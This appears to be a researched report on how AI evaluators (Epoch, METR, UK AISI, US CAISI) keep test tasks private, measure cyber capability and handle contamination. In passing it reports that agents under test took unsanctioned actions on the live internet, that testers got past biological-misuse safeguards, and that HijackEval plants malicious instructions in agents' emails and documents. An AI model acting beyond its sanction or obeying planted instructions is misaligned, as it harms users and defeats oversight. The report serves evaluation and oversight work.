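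FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September 2026, has no secret part. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Epoch published them with the code that runs the test. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that none of the problems had a known solution when they were selected in August 2026, so models trained only on earlier material had no answers to memorise. For later models, Epoch can remove any problems solved before their training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

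This works for published solutions, but a developer could still solve a problem privately at great expense, train its next model on the proof, and then have that model pass within Epoch's limit of $300 per problem. Epoch would not know to remove the problem. This is plausible, since Epoch itself complains that AI companies disclose little about how they obtained their most impressive mathematical results.

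Epoch used private tasks again in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark for agents that it developed with METR on a METR grant. Each agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing the source code, but it can run the original program and read its documentation. The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees while it works.

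Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* says that Epoch has released 22 of the 25 programs and kept three as a private test set. Two of the three count towards the public leaderboard, which covers 15 programs. With so few private programs, comparing public and private scores could reveal only a very large effect of contamination. Keeping programs private doesn't rule contamination out, because the benchmark uses open-source programs and a model may have read their code in training. Epoch therefore tests whether models have memorised the code. Agents rebuilt several programs that this check did not flag and failed on some that models appeared to have memorised, so Epoch thinks memorisation may explain some of the results but not most of them.

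## The UK AI Security Institute: private cyber ranges run under voluntary agreements

Unlike Epoch AI, which gave a sponsor a say over its test, the UK's AI Security Institute controls its own tests, but it depends on AI companies for the models. No law requires companies to share them, and in September 2026 the institute appears to have lost access to some of the newest models for 17 days.

### What the institute keeps and what it publishes

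The institute's private material includes a chemistry question bank and a biology question bank. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the institute's first two years of testing, each bank has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025, the best models scored about 60% higher than the biology specialists.

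Language models mark the answers using rubrics that experts wrote, and UK AISI calibrates the models' marks against those of human experts. If a marking model runs on a company's servers, the rubric goes there too, and it reveals nearly as much as the answer would.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* reports more than 80 automated cyber tests, and the institute has since added ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an agent to attack.

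The institute releases the software that runs its tests to the public for free, including Inspect, its framework for writing and running evaluations, and an extension for cyber tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Outsiders can therefore examine the software and run other tasks on it, but they cannot repeat the institute's measurements without its tasks.

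The institute mostly publishes results in aggregate. Many of the charts in its trends report show only the best score that any model had reached by a given date, and AISI says it is not trying to compare particular models or developers. One chart covers two leading systems that came out six months apart. Expert testers needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past the second's. The institute does not name either system, so readers cannot tell which company had the weak safeguards.

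AISI says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In its research agenda, it adds that its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and aims, and it leaves out its work on dual-use science (research that could help both medicine and weapons). But an attacker would learn very little from knowing how often reviewers found a faulty question or disagreed about a mark.

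UK AISI staff work in separate groups with different levels of access, and each group has a list of named members. The institute uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test. The code names, like METR's four levels of data, mainly protect the developers' secrets.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

The institute's first cyber tests were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The agent connects to a deliberately vulnerable server and looks for a hidden piece of text, the flag. The scorer only checks whether the agent returned the right text, so the institute can run many of these challenges in the short time it has with an unreleased model.

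In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described a trade-off between public and private challenges. Competitors post their solutions to public challenges online, where a model may learn them. But public challenges also provide a free human baseline, because the organisers record how long competitors took. When the institute commissions a private challenge, it has to find people to attempt it. By May 2026, the institute had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and was using experts' estimates for the rest.

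The private challenges were still unrealistic. Most ran only on Linux, on a few small containers (lightweight substitutes for separate computers) that could all reach one another. They contained few false leads and rarely any security monitoring. The basic score was all or nothing, so an agent that failed at the last step got the same mark as one that failed at the first, unless somebody examined the transcript.

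Ghanem's most interesting complaint was that the puzzles leave out the boring parts of an attack. Someone attacking a company spends a lot of time exploring its network and following leads that go nowhere. Designers of public challenges omit this work because competitors would not enjoy it, but it may be where an AI agent struggles most. In a range version of the bookshop task, the agent would have to explore the shop's whole office network instead of one folder, and much of what it found would be irrelevant.

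The institute found no ready-made ranges that suited it. Some dated from an earlier generation of AI. Others were for training people, and their designers had limited what trainees could do so that each exercise taught a particular lesson. Software can generate ranges from stock parts, but these tend to lack a coherent story, in which the agent can learn something true about one machine from a document on another.

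To build its own range, the institute needs firewalls between parts of the network, machines with different operating systems, and monitoring tools set up as they would be in a real company. It also needs a way to check whether the agent achieved the intended effect, which is harder than matching a piece of text. Containers are poorly suited to much of this, so the institute runs many virtual machines on each of its powerful physical servers, which gives it close control over the network.

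Few people have the skills for this work, and Ghanem suspected that most of them were busy defending real systems. The institute turned to SpecterOps, a security company, for help. On the company's product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the institute thanks SpecterOps for designing and building ranges that its research relies on. SpecterOps staff presumably know those ranges in detail, just as METR's outside contributors know the tasks they wrote. The company also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios for testing AI, so a developer could buy similar practice material without seeing the institute's ranges.

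### The Last Ones

The institute's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which the agent must take protected data from an internal database. Reaching the data requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute groups these steps into nine milestones to score progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range. Those runs used a standard harness that provided common security tools and compressed the record of earlier work when the record grew too long for the model.

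The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Much of the newer model's advantage came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

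The institute later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This shows why a result needs to identify the checkpoint as well as the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

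The newer checkpoint also became the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed after getting stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so AISI warned readers not to conclude from this failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI acknowledges that neither range had active defenders, that both lacked common security tools, and that agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The agent also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once given access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. Ghanem had said in his talk that he would probably want to check an agent's ability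 to avoid detection first, but more than a year later, the ranges in AISI's published results still could not measure it.

The small number of attempts also makes the measured success rate imprecise. If a model completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The institute let the model process up to 100 million tokens of text per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better than the published figures suggest.

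Both posts refer readers to a separate research paper for details of the range. They include no transcripts, so readers have to trust the institute that the complete runs solved the range as its designers intended. Neither post mentions whether Anthropic had promised not to log the first ten attempts, which included three complete solutions. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained on them before the institute tested the newer checkpoint.

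The institute's shorter cyber tasks were also becoming too easy for the models. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks, one-fortieth of the allowance on the ranges. AISI keeps that limit so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

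The institute is now building harder ranges with active defences. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, conclude from their own tests that capture-the-flag challenges may be close to saturation, and they also want evaluators to add active defenders.

### What developers agree to

Developers share unreleased models with the institute under voluntary agreements. The institute asks for a model that does not refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also asks to meet regularly with the company's own testers and see their results, so that it can check its findings against theirs. As a trusted tester, it can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

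In an early account of its methods, UK AISI described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, specialists spend another one to two weeks trying to get better performance from the model. A serious concern leads to several weeks of expert testing, which sometimes includes trials of how much the model helps people with a task. The institute called this a work in progress. The time available varies, and a company's release date may not leave enough for all three levels.

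To save time, the institute's staff write and review the experiments and draft the report before the model arrives. The draft includes the kinds of claim they expect to make. This works as a form of preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the data, and it makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards. Outsiders benefit less than they would from a public preregistration, because they cannot compare the draft with the final report.

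The developer usually sees the findings long before the public does. The institute aims to report to the developer before release, in time to fix problems. It also shares research with policymakers in the UK and US governments and with national security partners. The public may get a blog post that names the model, a chart that includes its result without naming it, or nothing.

It is less clear whether the institute can publish findings that a developer wants to keep private. UK AISI's early account of its testing mentions neither a right to publish over a developer's objection nor a developer's right to prevent publication. The institute does publish uncomfortable findings. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved. Some of these actions occurred in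 runs where the institute had misconfigured the task. Whatever the agreements allow, a company that dislikes a publication can refuse to share its next model, and the institute has to weigh that risk each time it decides whether to publish.

### The loss of access in September 2026

The first sign of trouble came in a letter published in September. In it, the institute wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, only organisations in the United States could use the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

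According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico's account rested on two anonymous sources, one of them a senior US official. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Some later coverage was more definite. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, for example, says the US administration blocked all testing bodies outside the US, which goes further than a request to two companies.

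Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list the others. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model is poor evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing. Narayan said he was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, and added that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

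### Whether testing should be a legal duty

Narayan had argued in evidence to Parliament on 8 July that the voluntary system was working, because Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given the institute their recent main models before release. He also said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The events of September weakened his argument, which relied on the companies' cooperation.

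In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a change in the law. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute's work but lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or that a company will disclose an incident. It also does not settle what happens when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

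That last point may be the strongest argument for a law. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But the companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. The institute can warn a company but cannot make it delay a release.

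The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

One of the better arguments for the voluntary system is that the institute relies on a company's engineers to explain a model's quirks and suggest ways to get the best performance from it. A law can force the company to hand over the model, but it is much harder to force its engineers to help. They might be more guarded with testers who could also ban their product. Keeping the two bodies apart answers that concern, though engineers may be guarded anyway if they know the findings will go to a regulator.

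A British law would also have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that US and Chinese firms outside UK jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by releasing it there later, or not at all. If the White House had asked an American company to withhold the model, the company would probably side with its own government over British law. A legal duty would therefore help most if a company lost interest in cooperating, and least in a dispute like the one in September.

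In its early account, UK AISI considered the science too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe. That is a good argument against giving a compulsory test a simple pass mark, but not against compulsory access, since the institute can find a dangerous ability without being able to prove that a model has none. Lawmakers would also have to define what companies must submit. eWeek raises the question of whether a test should cover only the model or also an agent with its tools, passwords and network access, which can do far more damage.

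In October, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks responded to the government's wider security plans. She welcomed their focus on reporting incidents but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access, whatever happens to the law. They suggest that it do more research on verification, the technology for checking that AI systems follow agreed rules, and help British testing companies become trusted suppliers. This would give the institute useful work if a developer or a foreign government cut it off again. It would not replace early access, because ministers could not learn from this work what an unreleased model can do.

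So far, the government has chosen a narrower measure. In his October speech, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in preparation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, and reduce AI-related risks to essential services. The amendments would partly meet the committee's later request for incident reporting, but they do not include a power to demand a model before its release.

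## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and tests shared between governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. Like UK AISI, CAISI relies on AI companies for access to unreleased models. But it has also downloaded Chinese models and run them on machines it controls, so their developers never received the tests.

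### Five agreements and a small budget

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the new name as a break with regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work of testing leading models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons stayed largely the same. By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The evaluations described here all date from its time as CAISI.

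Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Meta was not among the five signatories.

CAISI said when it announced the new agreements that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI did not include the text of the agreements in the announcement, or say whether a company may keep the test prompts it receives or object to publication.

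### Running the weights

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models avoid some of these questions. The first large one, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, gives the clearest account of the method. CAISI downloaded the GLM and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, without using the developers' APIs or any outside company's hosting service.

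If CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the bookshop task, the harness would send the shop's notes and the faulty code to a server that CAISI controls. Z.ai would receive nothing, so CAISI would not need it to promise zero data retention. METR does need that promise from the hosting provider when it tests open-weight models. A cloud company presumably owns the hardware CAISI uses, but that company did not develop the model.

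Running the weights also removes most doubt about which model CAISI tested. The weights are a fixed set of files, and anyone can download them and compare their checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. With a closed model, a tester sends requests to a model name, and the developer can change what runs under that name.

An evaluator that has a model's weights must still choose how to run it. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check for mistakes, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests, one of science questions and one of mathematics. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI's results describe the downloadable model, and it warns that developers' own APIs may behave differently,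 especially in tests of safeguards.

CAISI cannot do the same with closed models, because their developers keep the weights private. Anyone with a copy could run the model without paying, or train it to stop refusing requests. CAISI therefore tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based APIs. For the capability tests, it used versions that are not available to the public, with the outer safeguards switched off.

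CAISI's private tasks left its control when it tested American models but not when it tested Chinese ones. If an American company kept the prompts and later trained on them, its next model would have an unfair advantage over Chinese rivals on the same test. The GLM report contains no mention of retention terms for the APIs. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose enclave software could eventually let CAISI test closed models without exposing its tasks to the companies.

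### What CAISI kept private

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which were not public. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI calls this set uncontaminated but notes that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

The other private benchmark was PortBench, which CAISI built itself. An agent receives a working command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI published this description and the limit on how much text a model could process, and promised a fuller account later. Neither report says how many programs PortBench contains, which ones they are, or whether their code is already public. If it is, a model might have seen someone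 else's translation of a well-known program during training.

The GLM report names three more private tests. One, HijackEval, plants malicious instructions in an agent's emails, calendar or documents and checks whether the agent follows them. The other two measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. CAISI gives more detail on some of these tests, including that the cybersecurity test has 30 requests and that 31 public attacks were tried in HijackEval.

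### Public and private scores compared

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The largest differences between DeepSeek's account and CAISI's came from tests DeepSeek had not reported, including both private ones. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, V4 Pro scored 46%, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

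CAISI used one public and one private software engineering benchmark, so the public and private results are easier to compare. The table gives rounded scores from the two reports.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
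| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 33 |

V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 points behind on PortBench. The wider gap doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek trained on the public test or tuned its model for it, because the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, falls slightly more than V4 Pro's between the two tests. PortBench may just be harder, and so separate strong models from weaker ones regardless of where they were made.

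Two other results support that explanation. V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5, so a public test can also show a large gap. Among American models, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench. Some of that reversal could still come from contamination, since OpenAI's audit found traces of SWE-bench Verified in American models as well.

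To turn the separate scores into an overall ranking, CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. The version it uses gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro received 800 points and GPT-5.5 received 1,260, so the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

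The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits poorly with the way Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 change places. The two private benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, also made up about 30% of the total in the V4 Pro evaluation, counting only its nine benchmarks. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark for abstract reasoning, while PortBench was one of two for software. The eight-month estimate therefore depends partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

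### A government grading foreign competitors

An unsympathetic reader could summarise all this as the US government finding that US models do best on tests only the US government can run. The government's language has made that reading more likely. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) quotes the first DeepSeek report calling Chinese models "adversary AI", and Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

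CAISI comes closest to answering this in a note in the V4 Pro evaluation, where it states that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on their results. That would rule out dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well. The note accompanies a chart of benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, but the full table also includes benchmarks where it doesn't lag.

An evaluator who has committed to the benchmarks can still set up some models more carefully than others. An agent can fail because the harness misreads its tool calls, and an evaluator who expects a low score may not look for the fault. CAISI checked its V4 Pro setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a multiple-choice science test. This check would catch a badly damaged model but would probably miss a fault that appeared only when the model used tools, as it must in PortBench.

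CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, which an office determined to embarrass Chinese companies would have had little reason to do. In NIST's table, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 93.1% on a mathematics test that CAISI had developed, and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, although NIST's summary of the 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than comparable American ones. The 2025 evaluation also found agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions, but in 2026 none of the public attacks in HijackEval worked on GLM-5.2.

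Outside evaluations also find the overall gap that CAISI reports. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. When Artificial Analysis moved more of its index to private tests, the lead over open-weight models also grew. CAISI's finding that Chinese models trail is therefore fairly secure, but its estimate of the size of the gap is less so. To check that estimate, outsiders can download the Chinese models and rerun the public benchmarks, but they cannot rerun PortBench.

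### From unpublished tasks to unpublished results

Since the summer of 2026, the public has had less of the Center's work to check. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, the Center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Center still helps write public guidance, including the advice about AI incidents that NIST published in October with two security agencies. But without further evaluation reports, the promised account of PortBench is in doubt.

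The Center's position inside government is also weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent legal standing. In April the administration removed the Center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs the Center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the Center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others think a closer connection could bring the Center more money and influence.

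An executive order from June 2026 set up a separate, classified test of models' cyber abilities. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before trusted partners receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside that process can catch a mistake.

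It proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, assess the models before the agencies decide. Independent specialists could then look for errors without making the tests public. But the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which also oversees the National Security Agency, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

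The White House has also kept the rules of its wider voluntary testing scheme secret. It announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A custodian's good reasons for hiding its tasks from developers don't apply to the rules for using the results.

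### Sharing tests between governments

One government can make its results more credible by letting another run the same tests. In July 2025, an international network of government AI institutes reported on a joint test of AI agents. The participants included Singapore, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

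The institutes took their tasks from public benchmarks, so sharing them put no secrets at risk. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and did not set out to rank models. The exercise therefore offers little evidence on whether governments would agree about a score from a private test. To find out, one institute would have to give another its tasks and scorers, and each extra copy could leak. But the two could then compare transcripts to see whether a disagreement came from the model, the harness or the scorer.

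A year later, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A second government's involvement makes it harder to dismiss the result as American self-promotion. But Shen notes that the US models were unnamed, so even someone with every test could not reproduce the comparison.

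## How long METR's private tasks lasted, and what replacing them costs

Models had outgrown METR's suite by May 2026, about 14 months after METR published its first results. FrontierMath's Tier 4 took about as long to saturate after its launch. METR has published enough about its tasks to show why models outgrew them and roughly what new ones would cost.

### From 170 tasks to TH2

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used the first version of METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.0. Only 14 of the suite's 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. That was enough in March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours, with an error range of about two to 21 hours.

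In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. This brought the total to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's time horizon rose slightly, to 5.3 hours, and its uncertainty range narrowed to between 3 and 12 hours.

Version 1.1 did not last long. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. In its progress report for December to February, METR called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

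On most tests, saturation means that scores bunch up near 100%. On METR's chart it shows up as a wide margin of error. METR models the probability that an agent completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. The longest tasks in the suite take a person about 30 hours, so few tasks were hard enough to show where Opus 4.6's limit lay. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's margin of error for the model as 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

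Results on very easy tasks also began to distort the estimate. In March, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours (the figure after METR corrected a statistical error) to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The model's few failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve METR fitted to its results, so the curve crossed the 50% line at a longer task length. With more tasks of 20 or 40 hours, those failures would have mattered much less.

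The TH2 tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026, include the longer tasks that the suite lacked and others that call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models grade philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. It also reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. A longer suite of coding tasks would fix the margin of error but not close that gap.

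### Leaks or better models

Version 1.1 contained 34 tasks with public statements and solutions, about 15% of the total. These were one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. In March 2026 METR repeated the HCAST contributor's privacy check on newer models by leaving out all 34 public tasks. Most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, and some went up.

The exception was Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had solved four of the RE-Bench problems in 0–50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved the same four in 86–100%. A leak would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. METR also points out that Opus 4.6 is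 generally good at problems where the aim is to make a program faster or a model better. METR's explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on Anthropic's word.

If the explanation is wrong and the model's whole advantage on the public tasks came from leaked solutions, the leak would have raised its time horizon from about 7 hours to 12, or roughly three-quarters of a doubling. With time horizons doubling every four months, that would have shortened the suite's life by about three months. The 7 hours was still longer than the estimate of about 6 for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and models were improving on the private tasks too.

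This check cannot detect a leak of the private tasks themselves, but the January revision offers weak evidence against one. If recent models had learned the old private tasks, adding 73 tasks that METR had not previously counted should have lowered their time horizons. Instead, GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The evidence is weak because the added tasks may have suited the newer models better, and METR may have run models on them before.

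The suite stopped being useful mainly because models improved, though leaked tasks may have contributed a little. Its longest tasks were 30 hours long, and models were approaching that length on tasks they had probably never seen, so even perfect secrecy would not have kept the suite useful.

### Predicting when a suite will run out

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a short formula gives the time a suite has left:

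L = D × log₂(C / B)

D is the doubling time, B is the best current model's time horizon, and C is the ceiling, the longest time horizon the suite can measure reliably. The logarithm is the number of doublings from B to C. In January 2026, B was 5.3 hours and C was 16, a ratio of about three, or 1.6 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, L is a little over six months, so the suite should have lasted until early August.

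METR posted its warning on 8 May, after little more than three months. Even METR's staff had not expected models to improve so fast. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, revisits forecasts for 2026 that the writer made on 14 January. By February, the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

Part of the formula's error comes from counting from too late a date. METR bases its doubling times on model release dates, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, two months before version 1.1 came out. Counting from that release moves the predicted end to early June. The prediction also depends on the doubling time, which the formula sets at four months. That is close to the 131 days METR measured for models since 2023, but METR measured 89 days for models since 2024. Using 89 days and the earlier start moves the predicted end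 to mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month. But nobody could have known in January which doubling time to use.

The starting value was also uncertain, because METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The formula gives a remaining life of 10 months at the low end and less than two months at the high end.

The same calculation for March 2025 would have been even less accurate. The best time horizon was then about an hour, four doublings below the ceiling, and METR's published doubling time was seven months. The formula would have given the suite a lifetime of 28 months, about twice as long as it lasted. A custodian planning a new suite should probably use the fastest recent doubling time and start work well before the date the formula gives.

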